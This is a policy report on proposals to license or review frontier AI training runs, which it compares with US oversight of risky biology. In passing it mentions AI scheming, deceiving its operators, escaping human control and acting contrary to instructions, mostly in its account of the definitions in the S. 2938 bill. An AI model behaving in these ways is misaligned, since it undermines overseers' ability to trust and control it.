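# Proposals for a national board to review or license frontier AI training

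## What the proposals would regulate, and how dangerous biology is reviewed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies make these models in training runs, which use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to compute the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Since 2023, legislators, academics and campaign groups in the United States, the United Kingdom and China have proposed that a public body review the largest training runs, or especially dangerous AI experiments, before they begin. Some of the proposals would let that body refuse permission. Several borrow from biology, where governments have reviewed risky laboratory work since the 1970s.

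The practical effect of such a proposal would depend largely on which act needs permission and what happens to a company that goes ahead without it.

### Four things a board could approve

A developer licence permits a company to do a certain kind of work. The authority reviews the company's security, staff and procedures, and one licence may cover many models. Training approval allows one particular run and is given before the run starts. Because the model does not exist yet, the board cannot test it and can review only a plan, which covers the model's size, the data, the safeguards, and the developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do.

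A board could also approve individual experiments. A laboratory might want to train a small model to deceive its overseers, in order to study deception, or test whether a model can copy itself onto other machines. Neither experiment needs a large training run, so a rule that applies only to large runs would cover neither. Finally, release approval is permission to make a finished model available to users. Evaluators can test a finished model, which provides much better evidence than a forecast. But by then the company's own staff may have used the model for months, and someone may have stolen a copy.

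Public debate often uses "licensing" to mean both approval to train a model and approval to release one. A rule covering only release would let a company train any model and use it internally, while a rule covering only training would let a company with an approved plan publish a model that turned out far more capable than it forecast. A developer licence can cover both gaps if the regulator attaches conditions on training and release, so two licensing bills may regulate quite different acts.

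### Advice, money and law

An advisory body issues findings that another authority may lawfully ignore, though doing so can be embarrassing, especially if the findings are public. A body with binding power has legal authority to forbid or stop an activity, backed by penalties.

American biology has relied mostly on an arrangement between the two, in which the government makes review a condition of its funding. A laboratory that takes federal grants must follow the rules and can lose the grants if it breaks them. Privately funded laboratories are exempt unless another law applies. The condition can cover only the work the grant pays for, or it can cover the whole institution, in which case a university with one federal grant must also apply the rules to its privately funded work.

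This arrangement fits AI badly because the companies that train frontier models fund this work with investors' money and sales revenue. A threat to withhold research grants would mean little to them. A government could put similar conditions in its purchasing contracts, but companies can decline those, so a board with authority over every large training run would need a statute.

### Counting operations

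Most proposals for training approval also need a trigger, and the usual one is a compute threshold: a number of arithmetic operations used in training, above which the rule applies. A standard estimate for the number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six comes from counting steps. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and that costs about four more.

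Training a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20% above a threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens would take 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction.

The main advantage of basing prior approval on compute is that developers choose how much compute to use before training starts, so a regulator can apply the rule to a plan. Capability can only be tested afterwards. However, compute is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

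The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the Commerce Department for any model above that threshold. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a separate reporting rule for computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its full theoretical speed, would finish the example above in two weeks. The Commerce Secretary could replace these interim values. The order gave no official the power to refuse a training run. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but legislators have continued to use the 10^26 figure.

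### Recombinant DNA: rules that follow the grant

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is the oldest of the biological precedents. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, set it up in 1974, after a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments. At first its members were scientists, but in 1978 the government enlarged it to include people from law, ethics and public life.

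The committee only advised the NIH director. The requirements came from the NIH Guidelines, first issued in 1976, which forbade some experiments and assigned the others to levels of physical containment. Compliance is a condition of NIH awards, as NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) sets out. A local biosafety committee at the university reviewed most experiments. A small class needed national review and the director's approval, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug when it was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could compromise treatment. The review required therefore depended on the type of experiment, which the Guidelines classified in advance by expected hazard.

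The funding condition gave NIH a way to penalise researchers who held its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approvals. NIH penalised him through his grants, but he could not have been prosecuted under a recombinant DNA statute because none existed. Private companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was unwilling to rely on voluntary compliance, and in 1977 it passed an ordinance that made the rules binding on every laboratory in the city.

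NIH gradually relaxed the Guidelines as the feared accidents did not happen. The committee later reviewed individual human gene therapy trials until 2019, when NIH ended that role, renamed the committee and gave it a broader advisory task. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, with comments due by 19 October. According to CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, the draft would extend oversight to biohazards in general and reduce it for some low-risk work.

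This record is encouraging for people who want a board that can relax its rules as evidence comes in, but it is weaker support for a board that must restrain an unwilling company, because the scientists had asked for the restrictions themselves.

### The biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

The government chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to address dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The board has up to 25 voting members from microbiology, public health, law and security, along with non-voting officials from federal agencies. It considers only what the government asks it to, and its conclusions are advisory.

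The board's best-known case began in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. Both groups had NIH funding and had submitted papers to leading journals. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such experiments. The pause lasted until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

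In March 2012 the board reversed itself after reading revised manuscripts and hearing a confidential briefing. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. The revisions clarified what the altered viruses could and could not do. Fouchier's, for example, had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. There was also no workable way to share withheld details only with trusted scientists. Michael Osterholm, a member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that the agenda and the choice of speakers had favoured publication. Both papers appeared in full within months.

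The board may have properly changed its mind on new evidence, or it may have given way to its sponsor; the public record does not rule out either. The more serious problem was that when the board first met on the matter, the viruses already existed in two laboratories and only the text of the papers was left to control. In the terms used for AI, this was a release review, held because nobody had reviewed the experiment. The only binding decision came from the Dutch government, which required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript abroad, and granted it.

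### The 2017 review of enhanced pathogens

The next attempt moved the review to before funding. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, those that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework usually called P3CO. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, the framework required funding agencies to refer proposed research for review if it would enhance a potential pandemic pathogen (*HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, 2023). Such pathogens are likely to be highly transmissible and virulent.

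A group of federal officials from several disciplines, whose names HHS kept confidential, then weighed the risks and benefits. Referral to the group was mandatory, but its finding was only a nonbinding recommendation to the funding agency.

Only four projects reached the group over the whole life of the framework, according to *Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the preparedness office within HHS. The Hill reported in *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* that three had come in by January 2023, all of them from NIH. Two of the four were older projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and then fell under the 2014 pause, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

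Four projects went to review in about seven years, which might mean that such experiments are rare or that agencies did not refer all the projects they should have. GAO's findings lean toward the second explanation. A proposal needed referral if the funder "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had never defined the phrase. GAO asked for a written standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS did not consistently disclose how it weighs risks and benefits, or how many projects involve these pathogens. Outsiders cannot tell whether four was too few without knowing how many projects should have gone to review.

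The funder that wanted the research done also decided whether the trigger applied. Any AI board that depends on referrals could have the same problem. A numerical threshold would leave less room for judgement, though the developer would still do the calculation.

### Select agents: rules that bind everyone

The select agent rules are the exception because they rest on statute. Congress first regulated shipments in 1996, then extended the controls to possession and use in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The rules cover several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, including the agents that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. Anyone who holds a listed agent above the exempt amounts must register, whether they are a university, a company or a government laboratory, and regardless of who funds the work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture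 run the programme with their own inspectors rather than a board of outside members. The FBI checks each person who will have access. Possessing a listed agent without registering is punishable by up to five years in prison.

The select agent programme is mostly a licensing system for laboratories, but it also legally requires approval for a few kinds of experiment. For instance, a registered laboratory needs specific permission before it gives a listed agent resistance to a medically useful drug. In 2007 the CDC used the programme's powers to suspend all select agent work at Texas A&M University after the university failed to report that a worker was infected. The university later paid a million dollars.

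The list's weakness is that an unlisted virus stays outside the rules however a laboratory alters it, unless the result falls under another entry. According to MeriTalk, HHS officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged pathogen during an emergency would burden diagnostic and treatment facilities with reporting and inspections. GAO worried that the delay in listing a known pandemic pathogen leaves risky research on it without proper oversight.

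### American policy since May 2025

On 6 May 2025, a single policy was due to replace the separate federal reviews of dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work (NIH, *Implementation Update*). The deadline passed in September with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

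The White House published the replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 28 July 2026, and it is dated 20 July. The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, a wider host range or resistance to treatment, together with the prospect of significant harm to society. A new body reviews research that only might produce such an outcome, to make sure the research does not meet the definition.

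The reviewers are to come from fields ranging from molecular biology and biosafety to ethics and law enforcement, and the body must provide their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It should answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. It issues a recommendation, and the funding agency makes the decision. ASPR plans to run the body through a federally funded research centre to keep it independent of the agencies.

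The sanctions are heavier than before. An institution can lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Each recipient must also accept that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a university that falsely certifies compliance could face a fraud suit. An institution that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions and report risky work that others fund. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such risky work would require further legislation.

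Scientists disagree about the definitions. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible readings "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The ASM, a microbiologists' society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, expects the policy to impede outbreak responses, CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building biological models and software, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights a provision for the White House science office to convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

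Much of this depended on later steps. The 90 days allowed for setting up the review body ended on 18 October 2026, and the 120 days for agency guidance ended on 17 November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, kept all flagged projects paused until the agency had set its own requirements.

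### The Risky Research Review Act

The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. The board would decide whether an agency may fund a high-risk project, and its decision would bind the agency, unlike the outcome of any funding review so far.

Two kinds of research would trigger review. The first is dual-use research of concern on a "high-consequence pathogen", defined by a general description and a list of named viruses and bacteria. The second is any experiment that may make such a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The board could add to the list by majority vote and would make the final decision on whether a project falls under the definitions. Applicants would have to state under penalty of perjury whether their work is high-risk.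 The board could also choose to review a proposal that nobody had flagged, which directly addresses the referral problem of the 2017 framework.

The President would appoint nine members: an executive director, whom the Senate must confirm, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. None may have been a federal employee in the previous three years, and the President could remove them only for cause. The board could hire up to 25 staff, and the bill would authorise $30 million a year for it for ten years. Funding agencies must give the board technical help, but the bill forbids their employees to influence its decisions on research their agency funds.

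The board would have 120 days to decide by majority vote, weighing risks against benefits and considering whether safer methods could yield the same benefits. It would also set minimum containment and security measures for the work. Ordinarily, an agency could not fund the work without the board's approval, even if the board missed its deadline. In an emergency, the agency could fund the work temporarily if the board had not answered within 15 days. An approval rule for AI training would also have to settle whether work may proceed when the board has not answered in time.

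The board's binding power would still be limited to federal funding. A privately funded laboratory would not need its approval, and the most severe penalty for a dishonest applicant, apart from those for perjury, would be exclusion from federal funding. The bill is also more permissive than the July 2026 policy in one respect, because the board could approve gain-of-function work it judged worth the risk, whereas the policy rules out federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work altogether.

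An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), came out of committee in December 2024, too late in that Congress to go further. The committee approved the present bill on 30 July 2025, and Paul reported it to the full U.S. Senate without amendment on 17 September. *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' (AIP) bill tracker, showed no further action as of May 2026, and in January AIP listed the House companion only as introduced. Robert Redfield, a former director of the CDC, and Robert Moffit supported the bill in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (February 2026), arguing that final authority over risky grants should move from NIH to an independent body.

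## The Blumenthal–Hawley proposals of 2023 and 2025

The Risky Research Review Act, a biology bill sponsored by Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters, works through federal grants, which the companies that train frontier models do not need. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an outline for a licensing authority with legal power over private developers. Their 2025 bill kept the legal power but replaced the licence with compulsory testing.

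### What the witnesses asked for

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on 16 May 2023 to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he suggested "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold. His request covered both training and release, though "development" could mean a licence for the company or approval of each training run. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency to grant and revoke licences, Altman agreed, according to Gorrell's *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing*. He wanted the rules to apply to large companies such as Google and OpenAI and to exempt smaller, open-source developers.

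A capability threshold works better for approving releases than for approving training. Altman acknowledged at the hearing that a compute threshold would be easier to apply, but he thought capability was the better measure.

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists two other witnesses that day, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, had joined a public call for AI companies to pause work on more powerful models for six months, as Fortune (2023) noted. That pause would have stopped training, but he asked the senators for controls on release. He wanted a safety review before a company offers a model to a very large number of people, much as regulators review a drug, and an agency that could recall a model afterwards. Montgomery, of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

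Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) recommended a "testing and auditing regime" but did not propose a licence. Developers would test a new model at regular checkpoints during training, so that they could address dangerous capabilities early. The model would then have to meet set standards before release. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, oversee the process. The standards for finished models amount to release approval, but the checkpoints are harder to classify because the testimony gives no rule for a model that fails one partway through training. Amodei accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary.

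Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, gave evidence to three committees. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), his March statement to the Senate, he recommended that the government consider a regulatory framework and rules for tracking AI hardware. Blumenthal questioned him at that hearing, and the record of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee shows that Matheny urged special caution about open-sourcing language models that people could misuse. In his April statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked the government to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, but he mentioned licences only for chips.

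*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny's June testimony to the House, adds risk assessments before training and safety tests before release. He gave 10^26 operations as an example of a reporting threshold for training runs, four months before President Biden's executive order used the same figure. Matheny also supported a licensing regime when questioned in the Senate, but none of the three written statements recommends one for models.

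Of these five witnesses, only Altman included a licence for development in his prepared remarks. But in his opening statement in July, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal listed a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development" first among the standards he thought both parties could agree on. He cared less about the new agency's name than about its enforcement power and resources.

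### The framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The framework is a five-paragraph outline, not a bill. Its full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under the entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The licensing paragraph would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and the reporting of harmful incidents.

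The body could audit any company that sought a licence. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested considering whether state attorneys general should share its enforcement powers. It would also monitor AI's effects on the economy, including jobs, and keep a public database of models and serious incidents. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to limit movement between the body and the industry, and to limit capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Separately, they proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies.

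The outline sets no number or test for "sophisticated". Its example, GPT-4, was the leading public model when the senators wrote, but small companies and open projects have since matched it, so a rule tied to GPT-4 would now cover far more developers than it would have then. It is also unclear whether every company that must register needs a licence. The outline does not specify grounds for refusal, a deadline for decisions, a penalty for working without a licence, who would appoint the body's members, or how Congress would fund it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed that the government would need to define key elements before it could license companies properly.

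The largest gap is that the framework leaves unclear which act needs a licence. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article by a mostly Stanford-based group of lawyers and computer scientists, read it as requiring registration to develop a model and a licence to deploy it. Blumenthal consistently spoke of licensing the companies that develop AI, and still did at a hearing in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. The licence conditions fit a developer licence best, since they call for programmes that a company maintains continuously and across all its models. None of the conditions requires anyone to approve a training plan. A licensed company could apparently begin a training run of any size, and an unlicensed one might be able to as well if Guha and colleagues are right.

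Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed the idea at a hearing on 12 September 2023. Tech Policy Press reported that he asked for licences for advanced models and an independent agency. According to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2023), a Washington lobbying firm, he proposed release approval to Senator Jon Ossoff, saying that a developer should need a licence to sell certain models and should get it only after the model was certified as safe. He also said that licensing was hard partly because it was difficult to set a threshold.

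Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley never introduced a bill to create the licensing body.

### The 2025 bill

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill is much narrower and much more exact than the framework. It covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained using more than 10^26 operations, and drops the framework's coverage of facial recognition and other high-risk uses of smaller models.

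Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Some of its testing would be classified, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have long experience of classified work on nuclear weapons. The programme's staff would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. They would have to try to break a model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers would, and arrange independent assessments where feasible.

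Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary the system's code, training data, parameters and details of its training. The bill has no rule on how the department must protect the parameters, although keeping them on government computers would create another copy that could be stolen. A developer that did not take part, or withheld the material, could not lawfully deploy the system. The only penalty would be a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum.

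The 2025 bill proposes only to study licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing requirements. The plan would also cover monitoring of AI hardware and the possible need for a new agency. If the department took the full 90 days to start the programme, it would have 270 days of testing to inform the first plan, which it would then update every year. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. These options may include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

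The threshold would be hard to adjust in that time. S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary only propose a new definition, which would take effect if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, whereas Biden's executive order let the Commerce Secretary replace the 10^26 figure. Amodei estimated in 2023 that the efficiency of training algorithms roughly doubled each year. At that rate, after seven years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 8 × 10^23, and the bill would not cover the new model.

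### Whether the Secretary could refuse a model

S. 2938 bans deployment by any developer that has not participated in the government testing programme and provided material on request, but it does not require a model to pass the tests. After testing, the developer receives a formal report on the risks, and the programme develops "recommended" containment measures. The developer could then release the model immediately, even if it did badly on every test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for government testing before they reach the market, which could suggest that a model has to pass.

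S. 2938 does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for the tests. The Secretary might therefore argue that a company that releases a model before testing ends has not participated and is liable for the daily fine. If a court agreed, the department could delay a release for as long as testing took, but would have no grounds to refuse it afterward. This would resemble the 2017 review of enhanced pathogens, where referral was compulsory but the finding was advisory, except that the bill would extend to privately funded work.

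The bill does not restrict training. It defines "deploy" as providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, so a company could train a model of any size and use it internally indefinitely, provided it took part in the programme. The definitions leave unclear whether a developer's duties begin before training. A covered developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, which suggests that the Secretary could ask for information before a run starts. But an advanced system is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a planned model has not yet been trained. Even on the broader reading, the Secretary could demand the plans and fine a company that withheld them, but could not stop the run.

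Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also concluded that the bill would not let the department regulate developers or their systems. But it called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because of the compulsory disclosure and the fine, and predicted that the scheme would become active regulation. The description is fair, since a fine of $1 million a day is a strong incentive to cooperate. The prediction is less certain because, although the Secretary could recommend licences, Congress would have to pass another law to create them.

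### Incumbents and the competence of a regulator

Critics of the 2023 proposals often said that licences would protect the companies asking for them. The campaign group Americans for Prosperity, in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, said that Altman could easily support licensing when OpenAI was already established and had billions behind it. Much of the cost of an application is the same for any applicant, and a company with many customers can spread that cost more thinly than a new one can. Hawley had warned in July 2023 against a world in which "one or two or three corporations" control AI, and a strict licence could help bring that about.

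Guha and colleagues support the objection with evidence from other licensing systems. A 2015 White House report found that occupational licensing reduced employment in the licensed jobs and lowered the wages of comparable workers without licences, but studies of newly licensed health occupations found that service quality improved. For AI, Guha and colleagues expect heavy requirements to concentrate the market and, at the extreme, to act as a partial ban. They also worry that limits on open models would keep outside researchers from finding flaws.

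Supporters answered that the rules could spare small companies. Altman wanted an exemption for them, and Smith told the senators that licences must not be so hard to get that only a few major companies could have them. A high compute threshold would by itself exempt many small companies. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At two dollars an hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million, and a company that can afford this can probably also afford a review. Matheny also argued that government safety standards had helped American aircraft, cars and medicines win customers' trust, and could do the same for AI.

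This is a good answer for companies that train their own models, at least until computing becomes much cheaper, but it works less well for companies that adapt someone else's. S. 2938 covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use, but it does not define the phrase. A start-up that downloaded an open model above the threshold and retrained it for legal work might count as a covered developer, subject to the same minimum fine as Google, even though it had paid for none of the original training run.

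Guha and colleagues discuss another 2023 bill, by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would have licensed only platforms with many users and large sales. OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so exempting smaller companies could leave the next important developer unlicensed. A compute threshold avoids this problem, but it exempts small models that match the performance of large ones, and Guha and colleagues expect such models to become more common.

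Their other main argument is that a regulator might not be able to do the job. Crash tests work because engineers know how people use cars, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so it is hard to say which tests it must pass. Developers also update their models often, and the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new application. It would need technical staff whom the government struggles to hire and keep, and it might duplicate expertise that other agencies already have. Foreign developers could ignore it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter statement of the group's case, estimated that setting up an agency and its standards would take months or even years. Within days of Altman's testimony, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* had similarly argued that his proposal was not ready.

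Guha and colleagues also doubt that a licence would address the right danger. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reported that chatbots gave students useful leads on causing a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggested that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good. Amodei, by contrast, told the senators that the models of 2023 could already supply, though unreliably, some of the steps that people could not find on Google or in textbooks, and that models might supply all of them within two or three years. The Wikipedia comparison is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable. The argument for laboratory controls holds whatever a model can do, but it is a reason to regulate laboratories as well as models, and those controls would not address dangers such as loss of control.

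Supporters had less to say about competence in 2023. Amodei agreed that the science of testing was in its infancy and asked Congress to pay for better measurement. S. 2938 addresses the problem more fully, because the government would test models for most of a year before anyone wrote permanent standards. Guha and colleagues had themselves suggested trying out rules in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test products under supervision, before any licensing regime began. The bill's broad definitions also do less harm in a programme that only gathers data. "Loss of control", for example, includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Every current model sometimes does this, so none could meet such a standard for a licence. But the bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out, so the Energy Department would have to pay for testers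 and computers from its existing budget.

### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The administration has moved away from compulsory approval. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and, according to the Hoover Institution, ruled out reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing. Altman had also changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

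## Academic proposals to move from notification to approval of training runs

S. 2938, the 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the government test advanced models first and consider licences afterwards. Academics had already suggested that order, and in two papers they follow it to the point where a regulator could stop a training run. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discuss when a government should license AI development at all. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a duty to announce a training run could become a duty to get permission for it.

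### Why a release licence may come too late

In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors published a paper describing three increasingly strict ways to get developers to follow safety standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, a public authority could fine those that broke mandatory standards, or a government could require a licence. A licensing authority can act before any harm occurs, instead of imposing a fine after a breach. The co-authors worked at universities, research institutes, a law firm, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

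Anderljung and colleagues compare a licence to deploy a model widely with the approval of a new drug. They thought such a licence might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm, because someone could steal or leak the model before the developer applied. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is much cheaper, so a single stolen copy could give dangerous abilities to many people who could never have trained the model. One of their examples is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its parameters on several websites. A strict release rule could have covered LLaMA, because sharing it with researchers was a limited release, but it would not prevent a theft from the developer's own computers.

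Harm could also come from use inside the company. Developers give new models to paid testers and their own staff, and a company might never release a model that it preferred to use for inventing products. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all have provisions for developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. These provisions are closer to notification than to licensing.

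### What a development licence would require

Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the company or the activity. They suggest that to get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep registers of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks of each new training run before starting it. These requirements fit licensing the company better, since the company would assess each run itself and they don't require a regulator to agree with the assessment.

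Their ideas for later standards come closer to training approval. One would let training begin only after the developer had reached certain safety and security milestones. Another would cap a new model's training compute at a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better training methods. If that model took 10^26 operations, the multiple was four, and training had since become twice as efficient, the new model could use at most 2 × 10^26 operations, which would achieve as much as 4 × 10^26 did before.

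Anderljung and colleagues cite as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate for test flights, and the American select agent programme. They mention the programme's registration, security checks and inspections, which are all part of licensing a laboratory, but not its separate approvals for a few kinds of experiment. Those approvals are probably the closest biological precedent for approving a single training run.

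### When licensing would be warranted

Anderljung and colleagues would license only the riskiest activities, where evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and other forms of regulation looked inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing existing models could be too burdensome. They also wanted better tests, regularly updated standards and expert staff at the regulator, because premature rules could lock in poor practices and hamper safety research.

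The first condition is now at least partly met. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker than showing that it exists, but the condition requires only evidence of potential danger. It is harder to tell whether other regulation is inadequate, because the rules on internal use are so new.

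Anderljung and colleagues concede in an appendix that there is no rigorous way to tell beforehand whether a planned model will have dangerous capabilities. They suggest using a compute threshold instead, perhaps 10^26 operations, which a formula could lower as training methods improved. Alternatively, the rules could exempt any model likely to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. That exemption would narrow the regulation as evidence accumulated, but a new algorithm or better data could make a smaller model more capable than a larger one.

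### Belfield's three steps

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes moving from notification to approval in three steps, in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025. First, a company tells the government about a planned frontier training run. As models become more capable, the company must also submit a risk assessment, which could be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. The assessment would cover the model's expected capabilities, the company's security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on it, or auditors could do the assessment themselves. Finally, a regulator approves each run. If the company cannot assure the regulator that the risks are low enough, the run should not go ahead.

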